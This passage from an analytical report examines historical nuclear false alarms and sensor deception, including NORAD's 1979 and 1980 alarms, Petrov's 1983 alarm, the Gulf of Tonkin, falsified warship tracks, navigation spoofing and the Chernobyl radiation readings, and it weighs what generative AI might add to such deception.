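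The results depend heavily on decision time. In a crisis, the model's most likely values for the time an American president would have to respond are about 20 minutes for an apparent attack by land-based missiles and about 3 minutes if the missiles seem to come from a submarine. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, about 0.3 per cent of land-based missile alarms would remain unresolved at the deadline, compared with about 40 per cent of submarine missile alarms.

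The average result was a 2 per cent chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent a year, a 350-fold range. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never launch in calm times, the average fell to 1 per cent. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, reasoned differently, considered three routes to nuclear war, and put the expected probability over sixty-six years at more than 50 per cent. That is a little over 1 per cent a year, but the similarity only weakly supports either estimate because both rely on judgements about a few Cold War incidents.

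Guessed inputs are the main weakness of the fault-tree model. The chance that leaders would launch in a crisis is set at an average of 50 per cent, a figure that reflects ignorance about what they would do. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues relied on one case, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered a false warning and did not launch. Their formula turned this into an average launch probability of one in three. They also used alarm rates that were thirty years old and assumed that the Russian system worked like the American one. The historical record is little help in correcting the estimates, because 37 years without such a war could rule out only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for forecasting. In the model, for example, the median risk falls by about two-thirds if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each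 other's coasts and can prove it.

### Deliberate fabrication in the models

Neither Marsh nor Barrett and colleagues assigned a probability to fabricated sensor data. Barrett and colleagues included nuclear terrorism, in which an actual explosion or missile launch might look like an attack by the other country. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 scenarios, including various types of false alarm. A fabricated warning could fit among them, but a modeller would still need to estimate how often one occurs. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model has a variable for whether each intelligence source is truthful and allows one source to produce several signals, so it could represent a deceiver behind several apparently separate reports.

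Treating fabricated warnings as one more random event in the older models would probably understate the danger. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms arrive at a constant average rate and coincide with a crisis only by chance. They recognise that this may be wrong for terrorists, who might provoke a crisis or wait for one. Someone fabricating a warning could do the same, and could also fake a type of attack that leaves leaders only a few minutes to check the warning.

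## False alarms in missile warning, 1960 to 2018

The best-documented false missile warnings came from faulty equipment, misread signals and mishandled tests or drills, and none was forged. They are still the best evidence of how far forces move before someone objects and which checks expose the error. The alarm of 9 November 1979 most closely resembles a forgery because a realistic simulation of a Soviet attack entered the live warning system.

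| Date | False data and who saw it | Response | Duration | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Moon echoes that looked like missiles to a US radar in Greenland; NORAD | None reported | Brief | Staff soon judged the report false |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated mass attack; NORAD, the Pentagon, bomber headquarters | Ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
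| 3 June 1980 | Random counts of up to 2,020 missiles; bomber headquarters, the Pentagon | Bomber crews started engines; a Pacific command aircraft took off | 33 minutes | No sensor detections; senseless and conflicting counts |
| 6 June 1980 | Similar counts; the same centres and a reserve command post | Bomber crews started engines | 17 minutes | No sensor detections |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missile launches; a Soviet satellite control centre, possibly the General Staff | No known movement of forces | Probably under 10 minutes | Too few missiles; no radar confirmation |
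| 25 January 1995 | Research rocket that resembled a submarine missile; Russian radar officers, perhaps President Yeltsin | Alert within the command system, to a disputed level | Minutes; half an hour in one account | The rocket was flying away from Russia |
| 13 January 2018 | Text warning of a missile; the public in Hawaii | People sought shelter | 38 minutes | The US military had detected no missile |

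### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. It appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles.

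According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing a computer with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar explanation, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes this as a distortion. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

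Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memorandum to President Carter, which White House military aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious, so they began alerting forces. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that would have included the President. But the Pentagon and SAC also received some data directly from the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computer, and within a minute officers at both places noticed that the two sets of data did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars and infrared satellites were working and had detected no missiles or launches.

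Brown wrote that officers conclusively dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the computer transmitted test data for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. In December, NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, which is hard to reconcile with what their forces did during the alert.

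Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, without the President or the Defense Secretary on board. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. Brown assured Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Both statements could be true if the crews received information but no orders. But Brown was also defending the system, and he concluded in his memorandum that it was fundamentally sound.

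Carter was less satisfied. In a handwritten note reproduced in *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of official documents, he wrote that the alarm was a serious mistake and that Brown should have told him immediately. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, complained that Brown's explanation was an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and that nobody could work out from it what had happened.

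The alarm also damaged relations with Moscow. Five days later, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that senior American leaders had not known about the warning. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign and argued for a sharp reply. The State Department eventually told the Soviet embassy that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". The Soviets answered that their concern was natural and that they had not meant to start a polemic. Each government treated the other's behaviour after the alarm as a further reason for distrust.

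The 1979 data realistically imitated a mass attack and came from a computer that officers trusted, as someone fabricating a warning would want. Officers still recognised it as false within minutes because it conflicted with data that the satellites and radars sent to the command centres by other routes. A more realistic simulation would have conflicted with the sensor data too. If every centre had relied on NORAD's processed data alone, even a cruder simulation might have gone undetected for longer.

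The accident was also easier to handle than a hostile deception would have been, because nobody was trying to sustain the false alarm once officers began to doubt it.

### Random numbers from a faulty chip, 1980

The false data of June 1980 was much less convincing, but forces still responded to it. NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command centres to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. A faulty chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and its staff could not see what the other centres were receiving.

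The problem first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a reserve command post's display showed 9,000. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, officers took no alert action because the display was so brief.

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within about two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, a standard precaution when data was ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets. Six minutes after the first signal, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed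 by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Officers at all the command centres concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real launch and differed between centres. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who reconstructed the events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), finds that explanation far too generous. According to one NORAD chronology, the command had judged the information false nine minutes before the conference was called.

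The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off because the conference had begun. It took off after officers had learned the warning was false and stayed in the air for several hours.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false counts returned. NORAD promptly reported that there was no threat, but SAC had already sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC ended the crews' alert 17 minutes after the first false display and 13 minutes after the duty officers had closed their conference. In Podvig's view, the episode shows that a human in the loop guarantees little if the procedures assume that an attack could come at any minute. The operators followed their checklists, which had no option for data they did not trust.

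Hart and Goldwater were more reassuring. They considered the engine starts prudent and noted that senior people would control the many further decisions needed before a manned bomber could attack. They are persuasive about the risk of an American launch, but Podvig's criticism matters more for inadvertent escalation. When journalists asked whether an American alert could trigger a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

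### Natural signals and harmless objects

In other cases a sensor detected something real that people or software mistook for a missile. In October 1960 a new early warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. Staff quickly recognised the report as false.

In a more alarming episode on 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it, with high confidence, as a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes a call at four in the morning telling him that the missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

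An alarm in June 1978 had been easier to dismiss. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explained that it came from a radar that would have been one of the last sensors to detect a real missile. Officers could therefore doubt the warning before they knew that a computer error had caused it.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a new satellite system at a time of high tension. The United States planned to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing an exercise involving nuclear weapons. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above an American missile base in Montana probably caused the alarm. Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the base, a Soviet satellite and the sun lay almost exactly in line, so the reflected light could have reached the satellite's infrared sensors. As the light caught different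 clouds, the system reported five launches, one after another.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked these warnings. He expected a real American attack to be massive and decided that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. At first the lack of a radar signal was only weak evidence against an attack, because radar would detect missiles several minutes later than the satellites.

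Petrov distrusted the warning system because of his experience working on it. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs, and the Soviet Union had put it into service before it was fully ready. An officer who knew less about its flaws might have believed its warning.

Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. In a joint article, Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later recollections suggest that officers there were calling him for more information.

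On 25 January 1995, Russia's radar data was accurate but ambiguous, as *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* points out. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. To Russian radar officers, its flight looked like that of an American submarine-launched missile, which might explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia and other countries in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. Within minutes, they determined that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

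Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connects a Russian president with his commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) describes the conflicting accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the crews at the missile bases.

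Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and thinks it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. A weakened Russia had reason to remind other countries of its nuclear weapons, and the officers who ran the warning system wanted to prove their usefulness during a dispute over who should control it. Podvig rated the danger at three out of ten. He also said that standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching. If Soviet commanders followed the same rule in 1983, it was another safeguard against war that night, besides Petrov.

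### A false alert to the public, 2018

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 arose from a drill and involved no sensor. Shortly after 8 a.m., an employee of the state's emergency management agency sent a message to mobile phones, television and radio warning of an incoming ballistic missile and stating that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that investigated, found that a supervisor had begun an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill's recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The employee told investigators that he had believed the attack was real, although colleagues in the same room had understood that it was an exercise.

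After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, state officials learned within minutes from US Pacific Command that there was no missile, but the correction did not reach people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert, partly because the state's emergency management agency had not prepared for a false one. Commanders could therefore use military sensor data to rule out an attack long before the public knew the alert was false. Someone who deliberately sent a false alert, as hackers did through alert apps in 2026, could exploit the same delay without deceiving any warning centre.

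### What a forger could anticipate

Comparing the warning with a separate source of information resolved more of these alarms than any other check. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars worked properly, and the error was in the equipment that processed or transmitted their data. Direct lines from the sensors were therefore as important as the variety of sensors. Knowing that officers will make this comparison does not by itself give a forger a way around it. The comparison is less useful when the false information concerns a rival's intentions, because radar cannot show whether a conversation was forged.

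A forger could easily anticipate that a small attack might arouse suspicion, because Petrov's remark that nobody starts a war with only five missiles has been public for decades. The 1980 display was suspicious because a failing chip produced inconsistent numbers, which a forger would have reason to avoid. The 1979 simulation showed a large and coherent attack, so it would have passed Petrov's test. The test could also lead an officer to dismiss a real but limited strike. In 1995, a single rocket caused concern because Russian officers had imagined an attack that might begin with one.

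Political calm helped officers doubt the 1979 warning, but a forger can wait until relations are bad. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or Soviet missile tests, when officials might have launched bombers or done something worse. Petrov is a partial counterexample, since he doubted the satellites at a very tense time.

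Human doubt is harder for an outsider to predict, though in these incidents it usually had a specific cause. Petrov knew his system was immature, and SAC's officers could see that the numbers on their screen made no sense. A careful forgery would offer fewer such clues. Podvig also asks what would have happened in 1980 if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a simple count. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if the people there did not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

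Repeated false alarms could make officers doubt warnings too little or too much. After the third false alarm in ten days, Brown told Carter he was determined that the experience should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed that the staff were confused even after identifying the error, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The senators left that question open, and the events of 1980 do not settle it.

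### The limits of near-miss history

The number of known cases depends on secrecy and on what officials choose to count. A White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive lists seven false alarms between the start of the Greenland radar system in 1960 and December 1976. By contrast, NORAD held thousands of low-level conferences in 1979 and 1980, most of which nobody would call a near miss. The alarm of 28 May 1980 was almost unknown until 2012. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* warns that many incidents on both sides probably remain unreported or classified. Far less is public about Soviet alarms than about American ones, so comparing the two systems would have little value.

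Official accounts of the same event conflict. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, lists a Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June 1980. But Odom, writing that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that the response stayed below that level. Brown attributed the June alarms to a single chip, but later told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig adds that random 2s do not explain every number on the screens, including the 9,000 missiles shown on 28 May.

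Memoirs are harder still to check. Robert Gates says he heard the best-known story about the 1979 alarm from national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A third call cancelled the warning a minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter. These details fit the June 1980 alarm better. It began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington and produced counts of 200 and 2,020, and Podvig associates the call with it. UPI (2019) places the November 1979 alarm at 3 a.m., while Forden places it shortly before 9. The call may well have happened, but historians cannot safely use it to show how close the November alarm came to reaching the President.

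There is also no agreed way to measure how close an alarm came to causing a launch. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980, while the GAO thought the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. These judgements are compatible, because a crisis can begin long before anyone considers launching missiles. Forden believes that Russia was briefly poised for a full-scale attack in 1995, while Podvig sees no way the incident could have led to one. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about Russian procedure, which outsiders cannot verify.

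Historians can study only false alarms that ended safely, because no false warning has caused a nuclear war. These cases therefore cannot show how often the checks would fail, or whether officers avoided the circumstances in which the checks would have failed. A successful forgery could also be missing from the record of false alarms, because if nobody had discovered it, historians would still regard the warning as genuine.

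## Electronic deception and misread signals before generative AI

Long before generative AI, states fed one another false sensor data using metal foil, radio transmitters and, later, ordinary software. They have also used force after misreading data that nobody had forged. Both kinds of case help show how much generative AI would add to the harm that deception and honest mistakes could already cause.

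### Ghosts on enemy radar

On the night of 5 June 1944, while the real invasion fleet was crossing to Normandy, German coastal radar showed two imaginary fleets, one apparently heading for the coast north of Le Havre and the other for Boulogne. Aircraft from two British bomber squadrons produced ship-like echoes by dropping strips of metal foil, and small boats sailed beneath them. The illusion had to last only until daylight. The Allies had already bombed many of the radars that might have revealed the deception, and months of other deceptions had led German commanders to expect the main landing near Calais. Historians disagree about how much the imaginary fleets strengthened that belief.

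In the early 1960s the CIA built equipment that could make a single false aircraft appear on a Soviet-built radar. The project, called PALLADIUM, was meant to measure the radar and its crew, not to provoke a conflict. The agency was developing a spy plane it hoped would be almost invisible to radar, and it needed to know how small an echo Soviet operators would notice. CIA staff produced false echoes of different sizes while a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, listened for which ones the operators reported.

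In *Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat, the engineer who led the project, recalls an operation during the Cuban missile crisis. From a destroyer off Havana, the team made it look as though an American fighter was about to fly over Cuba. Cuban fighters took off to intercept it, and the team kept the fake aircraft just ahead of them. When a Cuban pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to shoot it down, the team switched the fake aircraft off.

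If Poteat's memory is right, a pilot sent to investigate a radar contact reported seeing an aircraft that did not exist. Witnesses who already know what the radar shows are therefore a weaker check on it than they appear.

The operation was also risky. Soviet missile crews in Cuba shot down an American aircraft during the same crisis, and a commander who believed the fake intruder was real might have retaliated against an actual aircraft. The team could stop in time because it was listening to the pilot, but a deceiver who cannot hear the other side would not know when to stop.

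### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that torpedo boats were attacking them. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases the next day, although there had been no attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, NSA historian Hanyok reconstructs the night from the agency's secret records. The study appeared in a classified journal in 2001 and became public in 2005. According to History News Network, senior NSA officials had tried to block its release, reportedly because they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the Iraq war.

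The officers had good reason to expect an attack. Two days earlier, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats really had attacked one of the destroyers, the *Maddox*, while it was gathering intelligence near islands that South Vietnamese commandos had been raiding under an American programme. American listening posts had intercepted North Vietnamese naval messages and warned the ship in time. President Johnson did not retaliate, but sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*.

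On 4 August a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted part of a message that seemed to tell several boats to prepare for military operations. The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase for "military operations" could also mean a voyage. But the Marines sent their most urgent kind of alert, warning that North Vietnam might be planning an operation against the destroyers. A US Navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an order about refuelling, but gave its version a lower priority and released it about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. The boats were salvaging two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August.

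Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, mistook the Marines' interpretation for an intercepted plan of attack. At about 9.30 that evening, the *Maddox*'s radar showed something approaching at nearly 40 knots and then turning sharply away. The crew took the turn to mean that a boat had just launched a torpedo. The contact was 6,200 yards away, but North Vietnamese tactics called for launching at less than 1,000. Both ships swerved to escape, and the *Maddox*'s sonar began to pick up what sounded like torpedoes, although the *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected none all night. Each swerve produced more of these sounds, which officers later realised were the noise of the ships' own propellers reflecting off their rudders.

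The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds in about two hours at perhaps as many as thirteen radar contacts. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. One of them, James Stockdale, later wrote that he saw nothing but "black sea and American firepower".

The crew of the *Maddox* reacted to a false radar reading in a way that produced false sonar readings, so the two sensors seemed to confirm each other even though their errors were not independent.

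Within an hour of the end of the shooting, Herrick reported that the "entire action leaves many doubts", except for an apparent attempted ambush at the start. He suggested an air search for wreckage in the morning. By 2 p.m. in Washington, less than three hours after the shooting stopped, Johnson had approved air strikes for that evening, but he wanted proof that the attack had happened.

The White House also asked the CIA whether someone could have spoofed the *Maddox*'s radar, as the CIA had spoofed Soviet radars. Poteat received the question with fragments of the radar operator's log. He asked about the weather, the sea and other ships in the area, but his boss told him no more information was coming. After an hour he decided he would have to take the operator's word that there were boats. He later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas, which make ships' radar unreliable,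 and concluded that there had been no boats. The true explanation was neither of the two possibilities he had been asked to consider, real boats or enemy spoofing.

At 2.33 p.m., the NSA issued a translation of an intercepted North Vietnamese message that seemed to be the proof Johnson wanted. The sender claimed to have shot down two aircraft and "sacrificed two ships". Shortly before 5 p.m., Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the evidence and settled on five points, two of which came from this translation.

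Hanyok finds several faults in it:

- The NSA had joined two separate messages into one.
- The Philippines station had translated the crucial words as "two comrades", which probably referred to casualties from the real fight on 2 August. The original Vietnamese text is missing, so nobody can establish why the NSA wrote "ships".
- The message was ready for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and someone must have composed it earlier still. It could not have been a report on a battle that was still going on.

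One NSA linguist recalled that the analysts were unsure which day the message was about. They made what Hanyok calls a mental "coin toss" and chose the day of the supposed battle because the message was intercepted while it was supposedly happening.

Better evidence was already available. Almost as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that crews were preparing to tow the torpedo boats, including the one it had earlier named as a possible attacker. The Americans had intercepted orders and tracking reports throughout the 2 August attack, but they intercepted none on 4 August. Hanyok identifies 59 signals intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack. The NSA's official chronology, compiled that autumn, included only six, all of which could suggest hostile intent. He found that NSA staff had taken genuine fragments out of context, but he found no manufactured evidence.

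Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, disputed other parts of Hanyok's study, but in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) he accepted that it had strengthened the case that no attack took place. Some witnesses had reported signs of an attack. According to Proceedings (2010), a US naval magazine, two pilots saw gun flashes on the surface. But a North Vietnamese message of 6 August summarizing the recent fighting covered 2 and 5 August and mentioned nothing on the night of the 4th.

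The extent to which the false data caused the air strikes is less clear. Johnson was running for re-election against a hawkish opponent, and two months earlier officials had drafted a resolution authorising wider military action, which the Senate now passed with only two votes against. Hanyok nevertheless finds it difficult to imagine Johnson ordering the strikes without the intercepts, because the evidence from the ships was so confused.

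Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same gulf and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Pentagon prepared another strike but also ordered a search for the next morning. The search found no debris or oil, and the strike never took place. The search may have been decisive, but Johnson also had less need of a strike because Congress had already passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution.

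### False ship positions

Most large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Public websites plot these broadcasts on maps. In February 2021 the maps showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false.

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, used a pattern in the false Swedish data to search for other cases. Nearly 100 American and European naval vessels had tracks that matched the pattern between August 2020 and July 2021. He found satellite images taken at the right time for 15 of them, and none showed the ship where its track placed it. One set of tracks put the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off the coast of Ireland,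 but the satellite image showed none of them there.

Some of the tracks showed events that could have caused a confrontation. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies appeared to enter Russian territorial waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, and two Russian ships appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate seemed to sail from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* reported that both ships were still moored in Odesa, about 180 miles from Sevastopol. Witnesses and a live webcam in the port showed that the tracks were false.

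Four days later, the *Defender* actually sailed through the disputed waters off Crimea. Ripley reports in *Russia and UK trade war of words over Black Sea incident* that Russia's defence ministry said a patrol vessel had fired warning shots and an aircraft had dropped four bombs in the ship's path, and that the British defence secretary disputed this account. No public evidence links Russia's response to the false tracks. Britain had sent a real ship into waters that Russia claimed, which is enough to explain a reaction.

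Bergman could not establish who made the tracks or how they entered the data. Observers mostly suspected Russia, but offered different motives. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Euronews (2021) that the track was probably a signal to the two crews that Russia knew what they were doing. *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests either mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent before the real voyage. The latter would be more dangerous, because a false history of intrusions could make a real ship's behaviour look worse.

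The false warship tracks look more like tampering than spoofing, the term news reports usually use for such cases. The ships were apparently not broadcasting, and the false positions appeared in data from shore stations, some of which were too far away to have received a signal. Whoever did this may not have needed to go near a warship. Bergman suspected a simulator similar to the one that produced some earlier false tracks, which came from a website that ran imaginary yacht races.

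More recently, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an Iranian supertanker seemed to leave the Persian Gulf and pass the US naval blockade on 22 and 23 November 2026, the first to do so since July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship, whose name means "Line Breaker", may not exist. It had no permanent registration number and no earlier voyages, and several tracking services did not show it. Analysts suspected a message from Tehran, and the tracking site MarineTraffic called the track spoofed. Journalists had this explanation within about a day, and there was no report of a military response. The US Navy had its own ships on the blockade line, so it did not have to rely on public tracking data to know whether a supertanker had passed.

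### False navigation signals

Interference with satellite navigation affects the crew's own instruments. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver may show no position, while spoofing makes it show a wrong one. Published figures often combine the two or cover only jamming. In the Baltic region, Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of interference affecting aircraft in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Suspected Russian spoofing made ships' receivers in the Black Sea show false positions as early as 2017.

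Jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships, reported that interference persisted in the strait and had increased in the Gulf, but it gave no count of affected ships. It also listed 181 security incidents in the wider region since March, including attacks on tankers.

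A crew that trusts a false position may cross a border or enter a minefield. A coastguard's radar would then correctly show a foreign ship where it should not be, and a second sensor would confirm it. The coastguard could still mistake an innocent navigation error for a deliberate intrusion. Authenticated navigation signals would reduce this risk, but they would not stop jamming.

### The radiation readings at Chernobyl

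On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops occupied the area around the closed Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine, automatic monitors began reporting much higher radiation. One reading reached 65.5 microsieverts an hour, against a usual range of 1 to 4, according to Forgotten Chernobyl's *Spike in radiation levels in Chernobyl explained* (2022). That level was far from an immediate danger to health, but it was alarming at the site of the world's worst nuclear accident, and anyone could see it on a public map.

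Ukraine's nuclear regulator said that military vehicles had probably caused the Chornobyl radiation spikes by stirring up radioactive soil, and many experts accepted this. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) rejected this explanation in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*. Hackaday's *How The 2022 CEZ Event Shows The Fragility Of Environmental Sensors* (2023) mentions two facts that support their conclusion. Wildfires in the area regularly lift large amounts of contaminated soil without causing such spikes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later found no significant increase in radiation.

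Wood's team thought a disruption of the wireless signals from the monitors to their base station was a more plausible explanation for the readings than a real rise in radiation, according to IFLScience's *Chernobyl's radiation spikes may be result of Russian equipment interference, argue scientists*. France's radiation safety institute suggested a technical malfunction.

Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, argues that someone may have fabricated the readings. According to Zetter's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, he had previously found weaknesses in a different make of radiation monitor and was asked whether hackers could have been responsible at Chernobyl. He obtained the data that the monitors had transmitted on 24 and 25 February. *Seeing Through the Invisible* (Santamarta, 2023) presents patterns in that data as possible evidence of fabrication. The patterns fall short of proof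 because they do not identify a person, a method of access or a motive.

Santamarta published *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024) on his own website, Reversemode. An abnormal origin would count against the soil explanation, but it is compatible with interference, malfunction and fabrication. More than four years after the event, there is no agreed cause. No government is known to have taken military action because of the readings, though someone could have used them to support a false claim that one side had caused a radiation leak.

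### How the cases compare

| Case | Access needed | Who received the data | Duration | What exposed it | Military response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom fleets, 1944 | Bombers and boats near the coast | German radar crews | One night | Daylight and the real landings | Uncertain; the war was already under way |
| PALLADIUM off Cuba, 1962 | A warship with special equipment | Radar crews and fighter pilots | One operation | A participant's later account | Fighters took off |
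| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | None; nobody forged the data | Ships' crews, the NSA, the President | About two hours at sea; years in official accounts | Doubts the same night; NSA records decades later | Air strikes |
| False warship tracks, 2020 to 2021 | Probably a public data feed | Users of tracking websites | Nearly a year | Webcams, photographs and satellite images | None known |
| Navigation interference, 2025 to 2026 | A transmitter within range | Ships and aircraft | Continuing | Other methods of navigation | None known |
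| Chernobyl readings, 2022 | Disputed | Monitoring staff and the public | Two days | Later measurements; the cause is unresolved | None known |

Deceiving military sensors in 1944 and 1962 required ships or aircraft close to the target and detailed knowledge of the enemy's radar. Researchers have used generative AI to produce artificial radar and radio data, but the technology does not provide the physical access needed to deliver false signals to an enemy's sensors. For this kind of deception, it probably adds little to what a well-equipped state could already do, and not enough to let an amateur do the same.

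Generative AI could add more where access is easy. The false warship tracks looked plausible without AI, and people exposed them by finding evidence the forger did not control, such as a webcam in Odesa. With a generative model, a forger could also produce false photographs and witness accounts that match the tracks, for many ships at once and with little effort. An investigator would then have to decide which pictures to trust. The satellite images Bergman used would be much harder to counter, because they came from the European Space Agency's archive.

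Only the Gulf of Tonkin alarm led to air strikes, though it was not especially convincing. Pilots saw no boats, and the commander's doubts reached Washington before the strikes began. Officials went ahead because they already expected an attack, had political reasons to respond, and trusted a few mistranslated lines that reached them through a secret channel at the right moment. To repeat this, a forger would need access to a trusted channel when leaders were ready to act, and better software for making fakes would not provide that access or timing.

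## Laboratory tests of AI-made images and signals

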